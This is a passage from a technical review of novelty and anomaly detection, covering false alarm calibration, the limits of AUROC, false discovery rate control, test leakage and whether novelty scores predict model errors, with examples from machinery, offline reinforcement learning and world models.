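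The most serious problem is that familiar inputs can change after calibration. Sánchez Andreu (2026), in *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems*, checked his own earlier results on vibration recordings from machines that ran until they failed. His detector scored each recording by the Mahalanobis distance of its network features, with a threshold meant to give a 0.1% false alarm rate. On other recordings from normal operation, the actual rate ranged from 0.05% to 16.6%, depending on the machine run and the network. He had used the same 120 reference recordings to fit the detector and to set its threshold, so the excess false alarms could have come from this reuse, from changes in the machines, or from both.

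Successive readings from one machine are also not exchangeable, because each resembles the one before. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) partly avoids this problem for a robot by using only the highest score in each run, so calibration compares whole runs instead of individual moments. According to the paper, the guarantee may still not hold, because new runs may differ from the calibration runs.

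### A threshold in offline reinforcement learning

An offline reinforcement learning agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour, without trying anything itself, and tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from the log. To find such actions, *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model to denoise logged actions, given the situation in which each occurred. The method flags a proposed action if its one-step denoising error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data.

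The percentile controls how cautious the agent is. A threshold at the 99th percentile flags about 1% of the logged actions, and one at the 60th flags about 40%. Wang and colleagues set the percentile separately for each task, between these two values. A lower threshold worked better when the log covered a narrow range of behaviour, and a higher one when it was more varied. They therefore tune the percentile for the agent's performance rather than for a particular false alarm rate.

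False alarms also do less harm here than they would in a hospital, because the method doesn't penalise every flagged action. A second network predicts the situation a flagged action would lead to. If that situation is familiar and looks at least as valuable as the one after the best familiar action, the method encourages the agent to try the flagged action.

To test the detector on its own, they took 5,000 logged actions, added noise to copies of them to make novel actions, and used the 99th percentile as the threshold:

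| Noise added to the action | Novel actions detected | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.2% | 0.9% | 0.964 |
| 1.0 | 96.6% | 0.9% | 0.998 |
| 5.0 | 100% | 0.9% | 1.000 |

The logged actions came from the same data used to set the threshold, so we would expect a false alarm rate near 1%. The rate may be higher on fresh data. The first row shows that a detector with an AUROC of 0.964 can still miss over 40% of novel inputs at a strict threshold.

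### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of inputs are novel, and a detector catches 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are novel and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct.

If the scores for familiar and novel inputs follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.98. That figure doesn't show that most alarms are false, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare novel inputs are. Raising the threshold until only 0.7% of familiar inputs trigger an alarm would make about half the alarms real, but the detector would then catch only about 68% of novel inputs.

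Wang and colleagues' results show the same effect. In their test with the weakest noise, 98.5% of alarms were real, but half of the test actions were novel. If only 1% had been novel, about 41% of alarms would have been real at the same detection and false alarm rates.

AUROC also averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. For example, two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.95. The first produces scores that follow bell curves of equal width for familiar and novel inputs. The second ranks 90% of novel inputs above every familiar one and can't distinguish the remaining 10% from familiar inputs. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the first catches about 22% of novel inputs and the second catches 90%.

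In Mittag and colleagues' tests on a simulated moon lander, the detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, was the slowest of eight to raise an alarm. It took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334, because its threshold was the highest score seen on held-out normal data. A detector with an AUROC of 0.839 took 49 steps. Another detector had an AUROC of 0.919 on stuck engines, but catching 95% of the abnormal readings meant flagging 51% of the normal ones.

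Converting the false alarm rate into alarms per day helps when a system runs continuously. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) applies a conformal threshold of 0.1% to sudden jumps in a reconstruction-based score. With one reading every ten seconds, that rate still produces a false alarm about every three hours.

When a detector screens many inputs, it can instead limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 20%, the procedure flags 50 inputs if all 50 have p-values of at most 0.01. About 10 familiar inputs would have p-values that low by chance, which is 20%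 of the 50. For the procedure to flag only one input, that input's p-value must be at most 0.0002, which requires at least 4,999 calibration inputs.

The p-values depend on one another because they share a calibration set, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average. Hennhöfer and colleagues give an example on space shuttle data with a target rate of 20%. In it, 18% of alarms were false and the detector found 99% of the anomalies. Their detector doesn't use reconstruction, but the procedure works with any score.

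### Tests that expose known failures

A good average on unrelated image collections says little about the failures described in earlier sections. Each of these tests targets one of them:

| Test inputs | What failure looks like | Known example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple inputs, such as blank or smooth images | They score lower than familiar inputs | A denoiser trained on CIFAR-10 rated house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-10 photographs |
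| Near-OOD inputs | AUROC close to 0.5 | Telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 |
| Flipped or mirrored images | The score barely changes | Mirrored head scans, with an AUROC of 0.612 |
| Familiar inputs multiplied by ten | The score stays the same or looks more normal | Cosine similarity, or PCA along the directions it keeps |
| Corrupted familiar inputs | Harmless noise causes alarms, or serious faults cause none | Sensor noise that hid the novel point in the thin-cloud example |
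| Each pair of data sets in both directions | High AUROC one way, below 0.5 the other | Top jets and QCD jets, at 0.912 and 0.365 |

Before running some of these tests, the designer must decide which changes the detector should flag. For example, it should flag a mirrored head scan but not a mirrored truck. The designer should also decide which corruptions are harmless and count alarms on those as false alarms.

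Varying the size of each change is also useful, because a high score on large changes can hide poor detection of small ones. When Mittag and colleagues made the lander's movements increasingly abnormal, the AUROC of their best detector rose from 0.608 at the mildest setting to 0.927 at the strongest.

Testing a detector on runs with no anomaly can also reveal whether its scores simply rise over time. One of their detectors appeared to separate abnormal readings from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.901, but its scores also rose late in normal flights. Treating the later part of those normal flights as abnormal gave an AUROC of 0.812. When they compared abnormal readings only with normal readings from the same moments, the AUROC fell to 0.539. Brand and colleagues' control, which gradually removes the signal, serves a similar purpose.

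A detector should also be compared with simple alternatives. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared several baselines for detecting simulated maps of matter in the universe that follow different physics from the training maps. Each detector's score was its average detection rate at false alarm rates between 0.1% and 5%. An autoencoder that compressed each map to eight numbers scored 0.131, while random guessing scored 0.013. A standard statistic of how clumpy matter is at different scales scored higher than the autoencoder, at 0.214.

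The test also needs enough familiar inputs to measure a low false alarm rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 familiar inputs, its true rate could still be about 1%. Sánchez Andreu originally reported that one detector crossed its threshold about 860 times as often on recordings from near the end of a machine's life as on normal ones, but that ratio was based on four false alarms.

### Keeping the final test separate

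If a designer picks the code length, noise level or distance measure that works best on the novel test data, the test result will overstate how well the detector handles other kinds of novelty. The designer should instead choose these settings using familiar data or different novel examples, and the final test should include kinds of novelty that had no influence on the design. Dai and colleagues enforce this by giving entrants no novel examples and no information about how those examples were made.

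Information about the test can leak in less obvious ways. In another experiment, Sánchez Andreu had defined normal operation as an early period ending at 20% of each bearing's total lifetime, which nobody knows while the bearing is still running. Most warnings came within a minute after this period ended, so the reported median warning time of 190 minutes mostly reflected how long the bearings went on to last. With reference periods of fixed length, the network-based detector gave useful warnings for six of nine bearings, with a median warning time of 1.5 minutes. A detector using ten simple vibration statistics succeeded on all nine, with a median of 74 minutes.

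The scoring rule can also make a detector look better than it is. Some time-series studies use *point adjustment*, which counts an entire abnormal period as detected if the detector flags any time step in it. Under this rule, a detector that flags 5% of time steps at random would get credit for detecting all of a 100-step abnormal period more than 99% of the time.

### Novelty is not the same as error

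A model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and make mistakes on a familiar one. A classifier trained only on colour photographs may recognise a cat in a sepia one, and it may misjudge a blurred photograph of a kind it saw often in training. A novelty score is useful for predicting errors only if they come mainly from unfamiliarity.

*Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) separates novelty from confusion in a *world model*, a network that predicts how its surroundings will change. The paper trains a small one on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The model's *surprise* at each step is the gap between its prediction and what it then observes, and the model is *confused* when surprise stays high for several steps in a row. Confusion differs from novelty because a model can predict a new situation well at the first attempt, or repeatedly mispredict ordinary ones.

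One experiment trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, to predict from a model's internal state whether the model's surprise was above the median. A count of recent surprising steps, with older steps counting less, explained about 80% of the variation in the probe's output. On a novelty detection test, the probe had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance, compared with 0.996 for reconstruction error and 0.966 for disagreement among five models. The novel states were probably familiar ones with noise added, which reconstruction error detects easily.

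In another test, he compared states with similar surprise but very different reconstruction errors. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.72, while disagreement among models reached only 0.550. This is weaker evidence that novelty and confusion are distinct, because the test uses reconstruction error to define the groups. The probe also separated the groups clearly on only one of the three tasks. On a swinging pendulum, its AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.40, because states with higher reconstruction error tended to follow slightly less confusion.

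A more practical test let an agent check its real surroundings at 30% of steps and measured how many of the most surprising steps it caught. Choosing steps with the probe caught 4 percentage points more than choosing them by reconstruction error on the cart and pole and 30 more on the pendulum, but 8 fewer on a reaching task. Choosing them by the previous step's surprise did about as well as the probe on the first two tasks, or slightly better. So a model's recent errors, when available, can predict its next error better than a novelty score does.

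Novelty can still be a useful warning when a model lacks training data. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, trained an autoencoder on the same data as a robot's world model and used its reconstruction error as a measure of confidence. The robot's planner then avoided actions whose predicted results had high errors. In simulation, this reduced the average distance between a rope's final position and its goal from 1.394 to 1.014, and it also helped with cloth and loose particles. However, each result uses the weight on reconstruction error that worked best for that task, and each task had only five test scenes. With particles, one of the other weights did worse than using no detector.

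If a detector is meant to catch mistakes, the final test should measure how well it does so. One can run the model on familiar and novel inputs, record which answers are wrong, and compute the AUROC of the novelty score for separating wrong answers from right ones. Repeating this on the familiar inputs alone shows whether the score also predicts errors that novelty doesn't explain.
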